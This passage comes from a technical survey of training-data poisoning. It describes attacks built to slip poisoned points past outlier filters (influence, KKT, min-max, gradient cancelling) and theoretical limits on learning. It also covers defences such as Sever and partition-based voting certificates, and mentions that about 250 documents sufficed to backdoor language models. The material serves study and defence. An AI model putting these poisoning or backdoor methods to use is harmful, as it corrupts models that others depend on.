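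The class means used by the sphere and slab filters are more stable. With two classes of equal size and ε = 3%, an attacker who gives every inserted point the same label adds 6% to that class. If all these points pass the sphere filter, they can move the class mean by at most 6% of the radius. Koh and colleagues therefore treated the two filters as nearly fixed and added their rules as constraints in the attacker's optimisation, which limits the search to points that should pass. Refitting the filters during the search raised the error on the Enron emails by only a few percentage points.

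As the paper defines the sphere filter, the defender calculates the class means before removing any points, so a very distant inserted point can shift a mean even if the filter is sure to remove it. This is a loophole in the paper's argument that such a point cannot move a mean far because the filter would remove it. None of the attacks exploits the loophole, because they all require the inserted points to pass the filter.

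### Why two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, crowding the inserted points together does not weaken the attack. The defender must train a two-class SVM or logistic regression with regularisation, after applying a fixed filter whose accepted region is convex for each class. If some set of N inserted points then makes the learner produce parameters θ, the attacker can get exactly the same θ by inserting at most N points in total, all of them copies of just two points, one in each class.

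The proof starts from the learner's optimum θ, where the gradients from the regularisation, the clean points and the inserted points add up to zero. Only one θ satisfies this condition, so any other set of inserted points whose gradients have the same sum at θ gives the same model.

For an SVM, a point with positive hinge loss contributes a gradient of −yx, and a point beyond the margin on its correct side contributes nothing. The attacker can drop the points that contribute nothing and, as in the earlier four-point argument, move the others in each class to their average. For example, two positive points at (−1, 1) and (−3, 3) can both move to (−2, 2). The sum of the gradients stays the same, and the new position still passes the filter. Points exactly on the edge of the margin may contribute only a fraction of −yx, so the attacker has to use a weighted average.

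In logistic regression, every point contributes a gradient whose size depends on its score. The attacker again uses a weighted average, which provably never requires more copies than there were points.

The number of copies in the theorem may be fractional, so a real attacker has to round it. The theorem also assumes that the filter stays fixed, but moving the points can change a filter fitted to the data, so the earlier analysis of fitted sphere and slab filters needed up to four points. With k classes, an SVM attack needs at most k(k − 1) distinct points, or 90 for the ten digits. Deleting exact duplicates helps the defender little, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

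### Three approximations to the attacker's problem

The attacker wants to maximise the trained model's test loss using εn points that pass the filters. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, and Koh and colleagues solved it approximately in three ways.

The influence attack uses the influence formula to estimate how the test loss changes as an inserted point moves. It moves the point a small step in the most damaging direction, then to the nearest position that the filters accept. Earlier gradient attacks moved every inserted point separately, but with the theorem, Koh and colleagues needed to move only two. The attack is still slow because each step involves retraining the model and solving a large system of equations. It can also stop at a local maximum.

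In the KKT attack, the attacker first chooses a model for the defender to learn. Koh and colleagues call this model's parameters "decoy parameters". A good decoy makes many errors on the test data but has a low loss on the clean training data, since training would otherwise settle on a different model. To create one, the attacker flips the labels of selected test examples, adds copies of them to the clean data, and trains a model on the result. (The paper's algorithm selects examples with a high loss before the flip, but its description of the experiments refers to the loss after the flip.)

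Once the decoy is fixed, the attacker can calculate the gradients of the clean points at that model. The attacker then has to find one point in each class, and a split of the budget between them, so that the inserted points cancel those gradients. For an SVM and a given split, this is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. Koh and colleagues tried 48 decoys for Enron and seven splits for each.

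The min-max attack improves on the algorithm that Steinhardt and colleagues used to calculate their bound. At small ε, that algorithm tends to choose points that the final model doesn't fit, so the loss filter can remove them. The min-max attack allows only points with a loss of at most 0.25 under the decoy. These points pull training towards the decoy, and if training reaches it, they have a low loss and pass the filter. On Enron, the error after the loss filter was 10% without this constraint and at least 23.7% with it.

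| Attack | Approximation | Error on Enron at ε = 3% | Time to reach 17% error | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Small gradient steps | 18.3% | 286 minutes | Slow, and can stop at a local maximum |
| KKT | Aims for a fixed decoy | 22.5% | 27 seconds | Needs a good decoy and is hard to extend to many classes |
| Min-max | Replaces test loss with training loss | 23.7% | 28 minutes | Needs a good decoy and suits only indiscriminate attacks |

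These errors come from attacks that kept the filters fixed during the search. When Koh and colleagues refitted the filters, the influence attack reached an error of at least 21%.

### The damage to text and image classifiers

On the two text data sets, the attacker must again round fractional word counts, which tends to push a point away from the class mean. In the earlier example with 0.2 of each of 100 words, rounding leaves about 20 whole words and increases the point's distance from the class mean from 2 to about 4.5. Koh and colleagues therefore limited the expected squared distance after rounding, and inserted each rounded document two or three times to keep the points close together. Without these two changes, and without the smoothed hinge loss and the concentration on two points, the influence attack could not raise the error on Enron above 10%.

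At ε = 3%, the attacker adds 124 emails to Enron or 750 reviews to IMDB. The min-max attack raised the error to 23.7% on Enron and 29.2% on IMDB, and the KKT attack raised it to 22.5% and 27.8%. Even at ε = 1%, or 41 emails, the influence attack raised the error on Enron from 3% to 13%.

Steinhardt and colleagues had reached 23% on IMDB with the same number of points. Their filters used the true class means and removed roughly 30% of the clean data, so part of the increase to 29% may come from weaker filtering.

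In tests on two-class image data, the influence attack raised the error on Dogfish from about 1% to 8% and had little effect on MNIST 1–7. These results agree with the earlier certificates, but the attack's failure on MNIST 1–7 would be weak evidence of safety by itself, because another attack can do more damage. At ε = 30%, the influence attack added 7.5 percentage points of error on MNIST 1–7, while the semidefinite program from the earlier paper added 39. In a separate test on all ten digits, the min-max attack raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7% with 3% inserted points.

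The sphere filter mattered most. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points on each data set in the influence experiments, and the loss filter did the same on Enron. The nearest-neighbour and singular-vector filters added almost nothing.

### When the attacker guesses the training method wrong

Koh and colleagues next kept the Enron attacks fixed and changed how the defender trained the model. In one test they replaced exact training with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, and in another they replaced the hinge loss with the logistic loss. The attacks remained effective against four of the filters, but the loss filter now prevented much of the damage. An attacker who is unsure how the defender trains would do better to choose points with lower loss, even if each does less damage.

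Koh, Steinhardt and Liang also varied the strength of the regularisation. Against the sphere filter, stronger regularisation generally increased the error, even though the filter removed the same points. A defender might expect the opposite, because regularisation limits how much any single point can change a model. But a strongly regularised model is less able to fit the clean and poisoned points at the same time, so it fits some of the clean points badly. The certified bound in the earlier one-feature example also rose when the defender allowed only small weights.

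Koh and colleagues take this as evidence that the attacks do not rely on overfitting. If they did, stronger regularisation would have reduced the damage. But stronger regularisation also helped the loss filter catch more of the inserted points in some cases, so weaker regularisation isn't always safer. With a tenth of the regularisation the attacker expected, the influence attack caused less than 10% error against the sphere filter, while the min-max attack still caused 22%.

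### Which defences still looked promising

Koh and colleagues concluded that simple outlier filters fail, and they doubted that better outlier detection would be enough. Even a detector built with exact knowledge of the clean distribution would have to accept ordinary-looking points, and an attacker can choose those points so that they all shift the model in the same direction.

A bounded loss, which Biggio and colleagues had also suggested, might help, but it might also let an attacker push the learner towards a bad local minimum. Defenders could also compare new data with a small trusted set, but it was unclear whether a small set would be enough, and an attacker might corrupt it. Koh and colleagues considered provable guarantees the best standard for a defence and pointed to early results from Sever, a new method based on robust statistics.

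### Reaching a chosen model

The KKT attack does not guarantee that training will end near the decoy, but the model-targeted attack by Suya and colleagues, described in the section on Mei and Zhu, has a convergence guarantee for convex losses. With suitable regularisation, after T insertions, no point's loss under the trained model exceeds its loss under the target by more than a constant times (log T)/T. The guarantee is stronger when the target has a low loss on the clean data, which supports the way Koh and colleagues chose their decoys.

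The lower bound on the number of inserted points comes from comparing total losses. Training will not produce the target model if another model has a lower total loss on the clean and inserted points together. Ignoring regularisation, the minimum number of points is therefore the amount by which the target's total loss on the clean data exceeds the other model's, divided by the most that one inserted point can reduce this difference.

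Suya and colleagues tested the attack on linear SVMs with no filter. They then calculated the lower bound for the models the attack produced.

| Data set | Error after the attack | Points inserted | Proved minimum for that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 5.4% | 1,737 (ε = 13.4%) | 874 (6.7%) |
| MNIST 1–7 | 9.8% | 5,458 (42.0%) | 3,850 (29.6%) |
| MNIST 1–7 | 14.1% | 6,192 (47.6%) | 4,904 (37.7%) |
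| Dogfish | 10.2% | 32 (1.8%) | 15 (0.8%) |
| Dogfish | 18.0% | 89 (4.9%) | 45 (2.5%) |
| Dogfish | 28.3% | 169 (9.4%) | 83 (4.6%) |

On Dogfish, the attack used about twice the proved minimum number of points, so fewer points may be enough to produce the same models. Each minimum also applies only to one particular model, and another model with the same error might require fewer points.

The KKT attack did about as well as Suya and colleagues' attack on these SVMs but much worse on logistic regression, where its optimisation is no longer convex. With 181 inserted points on Dogfish, their attack reduced the accuracy of logistic regression to 72.5%, while the KKT attack left it at 99.5%, slightly higher than before.

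### A threshold for each target

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, found a lower bound that is easier to calculate. For logistic regression without regularisation or the constant b, let t be y·score for a point under the target model. At the optimum, the gradients add up to zero. Taking the inner product of this sum with the target's weights turns each point's gradient into the number

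−t/(1 + eᵗ).

Let G be the average of this number over the clean points. If the target fits the clean data badly, G is positive, and the inserted points have to cancel it. But no point can contribute less than about −0.278, wherever the attacker puts it and whichever label it has. The attacker therefore needs

ε ≥ G/0.278.

If the attacker can place points anywhere, this many points is also enough, provided G is not zero.

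In the earlier example with ten negative points at −1 and ten positive points at +1, the reversed score −x has t = −1 on every clean point, so G is 0.73 and the threshold is ε = 2.6. The attacker would need 53 points. The score −x/12 makes exactly the same errors, but its threshold is only 0.16, so four points are enough. The threshold approaches zero as the weights shrink further, so it limits which models an attacker can reach but does not by itself limit the error rate.

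The earlier SVM example used the same argument, with a maximum contribution of 1 per point instead of 0.278. Least-squares regression has no such maximum, so an attacker who can place points freely can reach any target with an arbitrarily small share of poison. A filter that removes no clean points can make a target harder to reach but never easier.

### Attacks on neural networks

Neural networks have so far been harder to damage indiscriminately. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), Lu, Kamath and Yu tested several attacks on the full MNIST data set with ε = 3%. The basic min-max attack, which is designed to raise the training loss, slightly improved the accuracy of a convolutional network. Decoys made by flipping labels do not solve the problem, because networks tolerate many wrong labels. When Lu and colleagues added as many flipped examples as clean ones,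 the accuracy of two MNIST networks fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Their own attack trains a second network to generate all the poisoned images together. Like the influence attack, it accounts for how the victim's parameters respond to a change in the data. It was more effective than the earlier attacks on networks, but it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 1.1 points.

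Their 2023 attack, gradient cancelling, did much more damage. The attacker makes a bad target model by directly altering the parameters of a trained one, then looks for points to insert whose gradient cancels that of the clean data at the target. This extends the KKT attack to other losses and to neural networks. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, with 3% inserted points.

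| Data and model | Clean accuracy | 2022 attack | Gradient cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.4% | 2.8 | 23.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 5.5 | 13.7 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.7% | 4.4 | 13.2 |

Some of this improvement came from inserted images with pixel values outside the range of the clean data. When Lu and colleagues restricted the MNIST images to that range, the drop fell from about 23 to 11 points for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. A defender could easily enforce this limit. The attacker also knew the clean data and the victim's architecture.

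Lu and colleagues report thresholds of ε = 1.29 on CIFAR-10 and 1.08 on TinyImageNet for the two ResNet targets, which would mean inserting more images than the clean training set contains. They used the formula for two classes because it predicted the results better. The proved minimum for ten classes is about a quarter as large, and reaching it does not guarantee success against a neural network. An attack can also do a lot of damage without reaching its target. On CIFAR-10, 3% inserted points caused nearly two-thirds of the accuracy drop of the directly altered model.

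The same share of poison may also do less damage to a larger data set. Lu and colleagues (2022) ran the 2012 SVM attack and a later gradient attack on MNIST 1–7 with ε fixed at 3%. Both became less effective as the training set grew, even though the number of inserted points grew with it.

### Stealthy attacks on regression

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied an attacker who doesn't know which defence the victim uses. The attacker maximises

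α × (error of the poisoned model) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection),

after scaling both quantities to a similar range. With α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and a smaller α makes the attack stealthier.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measure the risk using two lines parallel to the clean regression line, at a distance of one standard deviation of the clean errors above and below it. The risk is the product of the inserted points' mean squared distances from the two lines, so it is zero if a batch's points all lie on the upper line or all lie on the lower one. Such points are far enough from the clean regression line to shift it, but no further than many genuine points.

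Inserted points do less damage individually when they have to pass the outlier filters. Suppose a quarter of the training data is poisoned and every inserted point lies one standard deviation above the clean line, with the same spread of features as the clean data. The fitted line then rises by a quarter of a standard deviation, which increases the mean squared error by about 6%. The attacker can do more damage by concentrating the points where they tilt the line. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison a large share of the data when it comes from many similar sensors, because one vulnerability may give the attacker control of all of them.

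Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested linear regression on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. The defences were Sever, the Huber loss (which gives less weight to large errors) and TRIM (which repeatedly fits a model to the training points with the lowest loss). Even when the attacker ignored stealth, some defences helped only while the inserted points made up less than about 15% of the training data. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences left the model less accurate than it was with no defence. The results for neural networks were similar.

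A small artificial example shows how a defence can increase the damage from poisoning. The inserted points lie close to the clean data, and the TRIM defence keeps all of them but removes several clean points. The inserted points then make up a larger share of the remaining data, and the fitted line is further from the line fitted to the clean data than it would be if the defender had kept every point.

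Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean, which fits a Bayesian linear regression and uses the uncertainty of each prediction to decide which points to reject. Unlike most earlier defences, it doesn't require the defender to estimate how much of the data is poisoned. They report that it works better than previous defences when a stealthy attack inserts many points.

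## Kearns and Li (1993) and Sever (2019): what any learner can and cannot guarantee

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang's attacks got past the common outlier filters. A better learner might prevent some of the damage, but Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) that no learner can prevent all of it. If an attacker supplies a share β of the training examples, no learner can guarantee an error rate below about β/(1 − β) for every kind of clean data. When β is 10%, this limit is about 11%.

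A learner can reach the limit by searching through every possible classifier, but that usually takes far too long. Faster methods rely on assumptions about the clean data. One of them, Sever, kept a spam filter's error to about 7% with 1% inserted emails, while simpler defences let it rise to 13–20%. Sever's theoretical guarantee does not weaken as the number of features grows, but it gives only the rate at which the error can grow, not a percentage for a particular data set.

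### Two rules that no learner can tell apart

Kearns and Li used the malicious-noise model, which Leslie Valiant had introduced in 1985. With probability 1 − β, the learner receives a clean example with its correct label. With probability β, the attacker chooses both the features and the label. The attacker knows the correct rule, the distribution of the clean data and the current state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power.

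Because the attacker can't choose which examples to replace, replacing them is nearly the same as inserting points. Out of N examples, about βN come from the attacker and (1 − β)N are clean. The ratio of poisoned to clean examples, β/(1 − β), is the poisoned share ε, so Kearns and Li's limit on the error is ε.

A simplified version of their proof needs only one feature, two inputs and two rules. A share q of the clean examples are at 0, and the rest are at 1. Rule A labels both inputs positive, while rule B labels 0 negative and 1 positive. The attacker always sends an example at 0 with the wrong label, which is negative if A is correct and positive if B is correct.

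| Example the learner receives | Probability if A is correct | Probability if B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, at 0 | (1 − β)q | β |
| Negative, at 0 | β | (1 − β)q |
| Positive, at 1 | (1 − β)(1 − q) | (1 − β)(1 − q) |

The two columns are identical when (1 − β)q = β, so q = β/(1 − β). With β = 0.1, q is 1/9. Whichever rule is correct, 10% of the examples are at 0 with a positive label, 10% are at 0 with a negative label, and 80% are at 1. The learner has to choose a label for 0, and either choice is wrong under one of the rules, where the error is 1/9, or about 11%. More training data doesn't help, because the data contain no information about which rule is correct.

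To reach a target error τ, a learner can tolerate a noise rate of at most τ/(1 + τ), and even below that limit it may need a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that if the noise rate is Δ below the limit, the learner needs at least on the order of τ/Δ² + D/Δ examples, where D measures how flexible the set of candidate rules is. When Δ is already small, halving it can therefore quadruple the data required.

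The limit for Kloft and Laskov's centroid detector, ν/(1 − ν), is also the ratio of poisoned to clean data. An attacker who controls 10% of the traffic can move that detector by at most 0.11 radii on average. This is an upper bound on the damage to one learner, while Kearns and Li's 11% is a lower bound on the error that any learner can guarantee.

### Learners that reach the limit

A learner can match the limit by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. The correct rule disagrees with at most the attacker's βN examples, so the chosen rule can't disagree with more than βN either. Even if all the examples it disagrees with are clean, they make up at most β/(1 − β) of the clean examples. With enough data, the rule's error rate on new examples is close to its error rate on the clean training examples.

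The proof of the lower bound assumes that the learner always gives the same answer for the same input. A learner that tossed a coin at 0 would be wrong there half the time under either rule, which would cut the error from 11.1% to 5.6%. Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that a learner that randomizes its answers can get arbitrarily close to half of Kearns and Li's limit with a reasonable amount of data. No learner can do better in general.

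Randomizing answers matters only if single inputs make up a noticeable share of the data, as the input 0 does in the example. Blanc showed that otherwise a learner with fixed answers can do about as well as one that randomizes. The lower figure is therefore more relevant for photographs, which hardly ever repeat exactly.

An attacker does more damage under nasty noise, where it can choose which clean examples to replace. Suppose 20% of the clean examples are at 0 and the attacker may change 10% of all examples. If it flips half the labels at 0, equal numbers of positive and negative examples remain there, and a learner that always gives the same answer at 0 may get all 20% wrong. Blanc's results give the following limits for β = 10%.

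| What the attacker can do | Lowest error a learner can guarantee with fixed answers | With random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a random 10% of the examples | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Choose 10% of the examples and replace them | 20% | 15%, or 10% if the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs |
| Choose 10% of the labels and flip them | 20% | 10% |

In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of noise for polynomial-time learners, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size. They can convert any such learner that tolerates malicious noise at rate β on every distribution into one that tolerates nasty noise at the same rate. They report that the conversion raises an error of x to about x(1 − β) + β, so when β is 10%, an error of 11.1% becomes about 20%.

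The gap can be much larger if the learner only has to work on one known distribution. For any multiple, such as a thousand, Blanc and colleagues constructed learning problems in which an efficient learner tolerates that many times more malicious noise than nasty noise, assuming standard cryptography is secure. A guarantee against inserted points may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who can also edit the data.

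### Why filters that check one point at a time fail

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that remain accurate when some of the data are wrong. Its simplest problem is estimating a mean. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) use this problem in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* to show why outlier filters work poorly when the data have many features.

Suppose the clean data are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each of d features. A typical clean point is about √d from the mean. With 10,000 features, that distance is 100, so a filter can't reject points that far away without rejecting much of the clean data. An attacker who supplies 1% of the points can put them all at distance 100 in the same direction, which moves the mean by 1. This shift grows in proportion to √d.

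Taking the median of each feature separately has the same weakness. The attacker can move each median only slightly, but the small shifts add up across 10,000 features.

Newer methods examine the points together. In the direction of the attack, the clean points have a variance of 1, but the inserted points raise the overall variance to about 100. A defender can find the direction of greatest variance by computing the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. If the variance along it is much too high, the defender removes points that are extreme in that direction and repeats the calculation.

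Once the variance is normal in every direction, the mean must be nearly right, even if poisoned points remain. If the attacker's 1% of the points add no more than 1 to the variance in a direction, they can lie on average only about 10 from the clean mean in that direction, so they can move the mean by only about 0.1. In general, if the clean data have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the defender can keep the error to at most a constant times σ√ε. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor without further assumptions.

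A defender can run this check on the mixed data without knowing which points are clean, but the check requires an assumption about how much the clean data vary.

The singular-vector filter that Koh and colleagues defeated treats directions of high variance as normal, but the robust method treats unusually high variance as a sign of an attack. A tight group of inserted points that passed the earlier filter would therefore stand out under the robust method.

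### Sever, step by step

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, which they revised in 2019, applied this idea to the gradients of the training points. As in the KKT attack, inserted points hold the model in a bad position by cancelling the gradients of the clean ones. A small group can do this only if its gradients are large and point in a similar direction. Sever works as follows:

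1. Train a model on all the data.
2. Calculate the gradient of each point's loss at the trained model, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them.
4. Score each point by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. Remove points with the highest scores and train again.
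6. Repeat until the variance in the top direction is no longer suspicious.

The three-point regression from the section on Mei and Zhu shows how gradients can identify an inserted point that losses miss. The clean points are (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −1), and the attacker flattens the line by inserting (20, 0.1). The flat line misses two of the clean points by 1 and the inserted point by 0.1, so a filter that removes points with high losses would remove clean points first. But the clean points' gradients are 1, 0 and 1, and the inserted point's gradient is −2, which gives scores of 1, 0, 1 and 4. Removing the point with the highest score restores the original line.

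In the version with a proof, Sever draws a random threshold between zero and the highest score and removes every point whose score reaches it. In this example, it always removes the inserted point and has a 25% chance of removing each clean point with a score of 1. A point's chance of removal is proportional to its score, so the filter removes more poisoned points than clean ones on average as long as the poisoned points account for more than half of the total score.

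The proof assumes that the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, for every model the learner could choose, and that there is enough clean data for the average gradient to be accurate. The attacker can replace a share ε of the sample, which is a stronger attack than inserting points. With probability at least 90%, Sever returns a model at which the true average gradient has length at most a constant times σ√ε, apart from any inaccuracy in the training.

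If the loss is convex, a small gradient means that the model's loss on new data is close to the lowest possible, but a neural network with a small gradient can still be a poor model. The guarantee for an SVM is also weaker. If the features have bounded variance and not too many points lie near any one flat surface, the extra hinge loss is at most ε^(1/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. To halve this bound, the poisoned share ε must fall by a factor of 16.

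### Sever against the attacks on spam filters

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on the Enron emails with attacks generated by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang's method. They tried 96 attack settings for each share of poisoned data, trained linear SVMs, and ran two rounds of removal. Without poisoning, the error was 3%.

At ε = 1%, the highest error with Sever was 7.3%. With five simpler defences, or with no defence, the highest errors ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. These defences included removing points with high losses and removing points with large gradients regardless of direction.

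At ε = 3%, the highest error with Sever rose to 13.5%. The error stayed below about 7% for 42 of the 48 attacks that Diakonikolas and colleagues examined. In the other six, the poisoned model classified some of the inserted emails correctly. These emails had a gradient of zero, so Sever could detect them only after it had removed other inserted points and retrained. With a third round, the error was at most 7.4% for all six attacks.

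The attacks were designed to evade other filters, and choosing the most damaging of 96 settings is a weaker test than designing an attack against Sever. An attacker who knew about the rounds might hide more points behind one another. Diakonikolas and colleagues used the true value of ε, which a real defender wouldn't know, to decide how many points to remove.

Sever's main assumption may also fail on other data. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real gradients often vary a lot in a few directions even without an attack, and they leave a version that allows for this to future work.

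### Learning a linear separator in polynomial time

Sever covers many kinds of model. A separate group of results covers only linear classifiers and concerns how large β can be if a polynomial-time learner has to reach a target error τ. Kearns and Li's limit means β can't exceed about τ for arbitrary data. Their efficient method tolerated only about τ/d, where d is the number of features.

Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, raised this to a constant times τ. They assumed that the clean inputs have an isotropic log-concave distribution, which means that the logarithm of the density is concave, as it is for a Gaussian, and that the inputs have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009) had tolerated about τ³/log²(d/τ) under the same assumption by removing points that were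 extreme in directions of high variance.

A single round of hinge-loss minimisation tolerates a poisoned fraction of only about τ²/√d, because the attacker can put all the poisoned points directly opposite the correct direction. Awasthi and colleagues therefore trained in stages. At each stage, they kept only the examples in a narrow band around the current boundary, gave less weight to points that made the variance in the band too high, and minimised a hinge loss scaled to the band's width. Each new boundary had a lower error, so the next band could be narrower. Outside the band, the remaining candidate classifiers nearly agree, and poisoned points far from the boundary no longer have any effect.

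*Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) removes the dependence on τ by making stronger assumptions. The clean data must form at most 64 equally large log-concave clusters, and every clean point must lie at least a certain distance from the correct boundary. The learner finds weights for the training points that keep the variance low in every direction, then minimises the weighted hinge loss. It tolerates a noise rate of 1/2³², however low the target error is.

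Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, explains when Kearns and Li's argument still works despite this apparent contradiction. With such a gap around the boundary, each cluster lies entirely on one side, so two candidate rules can disagree only about whole clusters. If there are 64 clusters, the attacker has to match at least 1/64 of the clean data, which requires at least 1/65 of all examples, or about 1.5%. Shen's rate is far below that. With enough small clusters, the lower limit on the error applies again, even with the gap.

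Zeng and Shen (2025), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, extended the result to classifiers that use only s of the d features. The amount of data needed grows with s² and a power of log d, instead of with d. They state a noise rate limit of 1/2²⁸, but report that more careful constants would allow 1/(512k²) for k clusters, or about 0.05% for two clusters.

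Li also showed that these very small rates result partly from checking only the variance. If 1% of the points are 10 standard deviations away, they add just 1 to the variance, which may not look suspicious, but 100 to the average fourth power of the distance. A learner that checks higher powers can tolerate more noise, but its running time increases with each power, and the tolerated rate never approaches one half. Li's lower bounds apply only to methods that judge the data by such averages, so a different kind of algorithm might do better.

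| Work | Assumptions about the clean data | Noise rate β tolerated in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | None | About τ/d |
| Klivans, Long and Servedio | Isotropic log-concave | About τ³/log²(d/τ) |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Isotropic log-concave | A constant times τ |
| Shen | Up to 64 log-concave clusters, far from the boundary | 1/2³² |
| Zeng and Shen | As for Shen, with few relevant features | 1/2²⁸ |

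### Rates of growth and actual numbers

Most of these results are asymptotic, meaning they describe how a quantity grows but omit constant factors, so the order of the table can be misleading for a particular data set. With the 784 features of an MNIST image and a target error of 1%, τ/d is about 0.000013, while τ³/log²(d/τ) is about 0.000000008. If the omitted constants were equal, the 2009 result would exceed Kearns and Li's only above about four million features.

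With the constants Shen states, 784 features, a target error of 1% and a 10% chance of failure, the theorem requires about six trillion training examples, of which about 1,400 could be poisoned. Every clean point must also be at least 85 standard deviations from the boundary, measured with the largest standard deviation allowed within a cluster. Shen made little effort to improve the constants, so the theorem mainly shows that a polynomial-time learner can tolerate a fixed noise rate at all.

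Polynomial running time can be just as impractical. In *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved that a learner that knows the distribution of the clean inputs can reach an error of 2β + τ under nasty noise for many kinds of rule. For regions bounded by several flat surfaces, the running time is d raised to a power that grows like 1/τ⁸. At τ = 0.1, the factor of 1/τ⁸ in that power is 100 million.

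Steinhardt and colleagues' method gives a usable number, such as the 7% limit for MNIST 1–7, but each number applies to only one data set, and computing it requires the clean data. The asymptotic results cover every data set that meets their assumptions and don't require the learner to know which points are clean. However, a defender can't fully verify those assumptions from a poisoned sample, or convert most of the guarantees into an error rate without the constants.

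Klivans and colleagues also proved a guarantee that depends partly on the data received. It covers attackers who can only insert points, even if the inserted points outnumber the clean ones. The error on clean data is at most τ plus the number of mistakes that the best rule makes on the whole training set, divided by the number of clean points. Suppose a defender has 30,000 examples, knows that at least 10,000 are clean, and finds a rule that makes 600 mistakes across all 30,000. The guaranteed error is then 6% plus τ. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier check on the total training loss, but here it applies to the best rule available. They also proved that, in general, no learner can improve the mistake term by more than a factor of two. The defender must still know the distribution of the clean inputs, and the method works only for rules that low-degree polynomials can approximate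 closely from above and below.

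## Certificates that count poisoned points: voting ensembles and exact computation

A limit on a model's average loss or overall error rate doesn't show which inputs an attacker can make the model get wrong. Someone who depends on one answer, such as whether a file is safe to open, needs to know how many training points an attacker would have to add to change it. A defender can calculate this number from the training data they received, without knowing which points are clean.

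The main method trains many models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote. Levine and Feizi used it to protect the correct answers for half of the MNIST test images against 509 inserted images, but for half of the CIFAR-10 test images against only nine. For a single model trained in the usual way, exact calculations have succeeded only on very small problems or against attackers who can change just the labels. The number of poisoned points also matters in practice, because about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

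### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi's method, Deep Partition Aggregation, works as follows:

1. Assign each training point to one of k parts with a hash function, which turns the point's own content into a number.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give each new input the label that the most models choose.

For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided by k and used the remainder as the number of the part. With this hash function, an inserted point changes only the part it lands in, so it can change at most one vote. If they had instead assigned images to the parts in rotation, one image inserted at the front would have moved every later image to a different part. They also sorted each part before training and fixed the random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same model.

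Suppose there are 250 models, of which 180 vote "ship" and 70 vote "truck". An inserted point can at worst turn one "ship" vote into a "truck" vote, which narrows the gap of 110 by two. After 54 insertions the vote is still at least 126 to 124, and after 55 it may be 125 to 125. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the answer is safe against 55 insertions if that class is "ship" and against 54 if it is "truck". In general, the answer is safe against

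⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

insertions, where n₁ is the number of votes for the winner, n₂ is the number for a rival class, and t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With several rivals, the defender takes the smallest result.

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which one inserted point gives the attacker full control of a model's vote. The guarantee therefore needs no outlier filter, no convex loss and no assumption about the clean distribution. An attacker who knows the hash function can target particular parts, but a thousand points in the same part still control only one vote. Deleting a point also affects only one part, but editing a point can affect two, because the edited version may belong in a different part. An edit therefore counts as two changes.

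The argument also applies to data that is already poisoned. If the vote of 180 to 70 came from data that included 50 inserted points, removing them would change at most 50 votes, so the majority vote of models trained on the clean data would have been the same. The defender still has to assume some limit on the number of inserted points, and the certificate doesn't show that the answer is correct, since the clean models might have been wrong too.

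### The price of splitting the data

Levine and Feizi measured certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and whose predictions cannot be altered by a given number of changes to the training data. Under this measure, the attacker can choose a different set of changes for each test input, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the accuracy after any single attack of that size.

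The table shows their results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 43-class set of German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Data set | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
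| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
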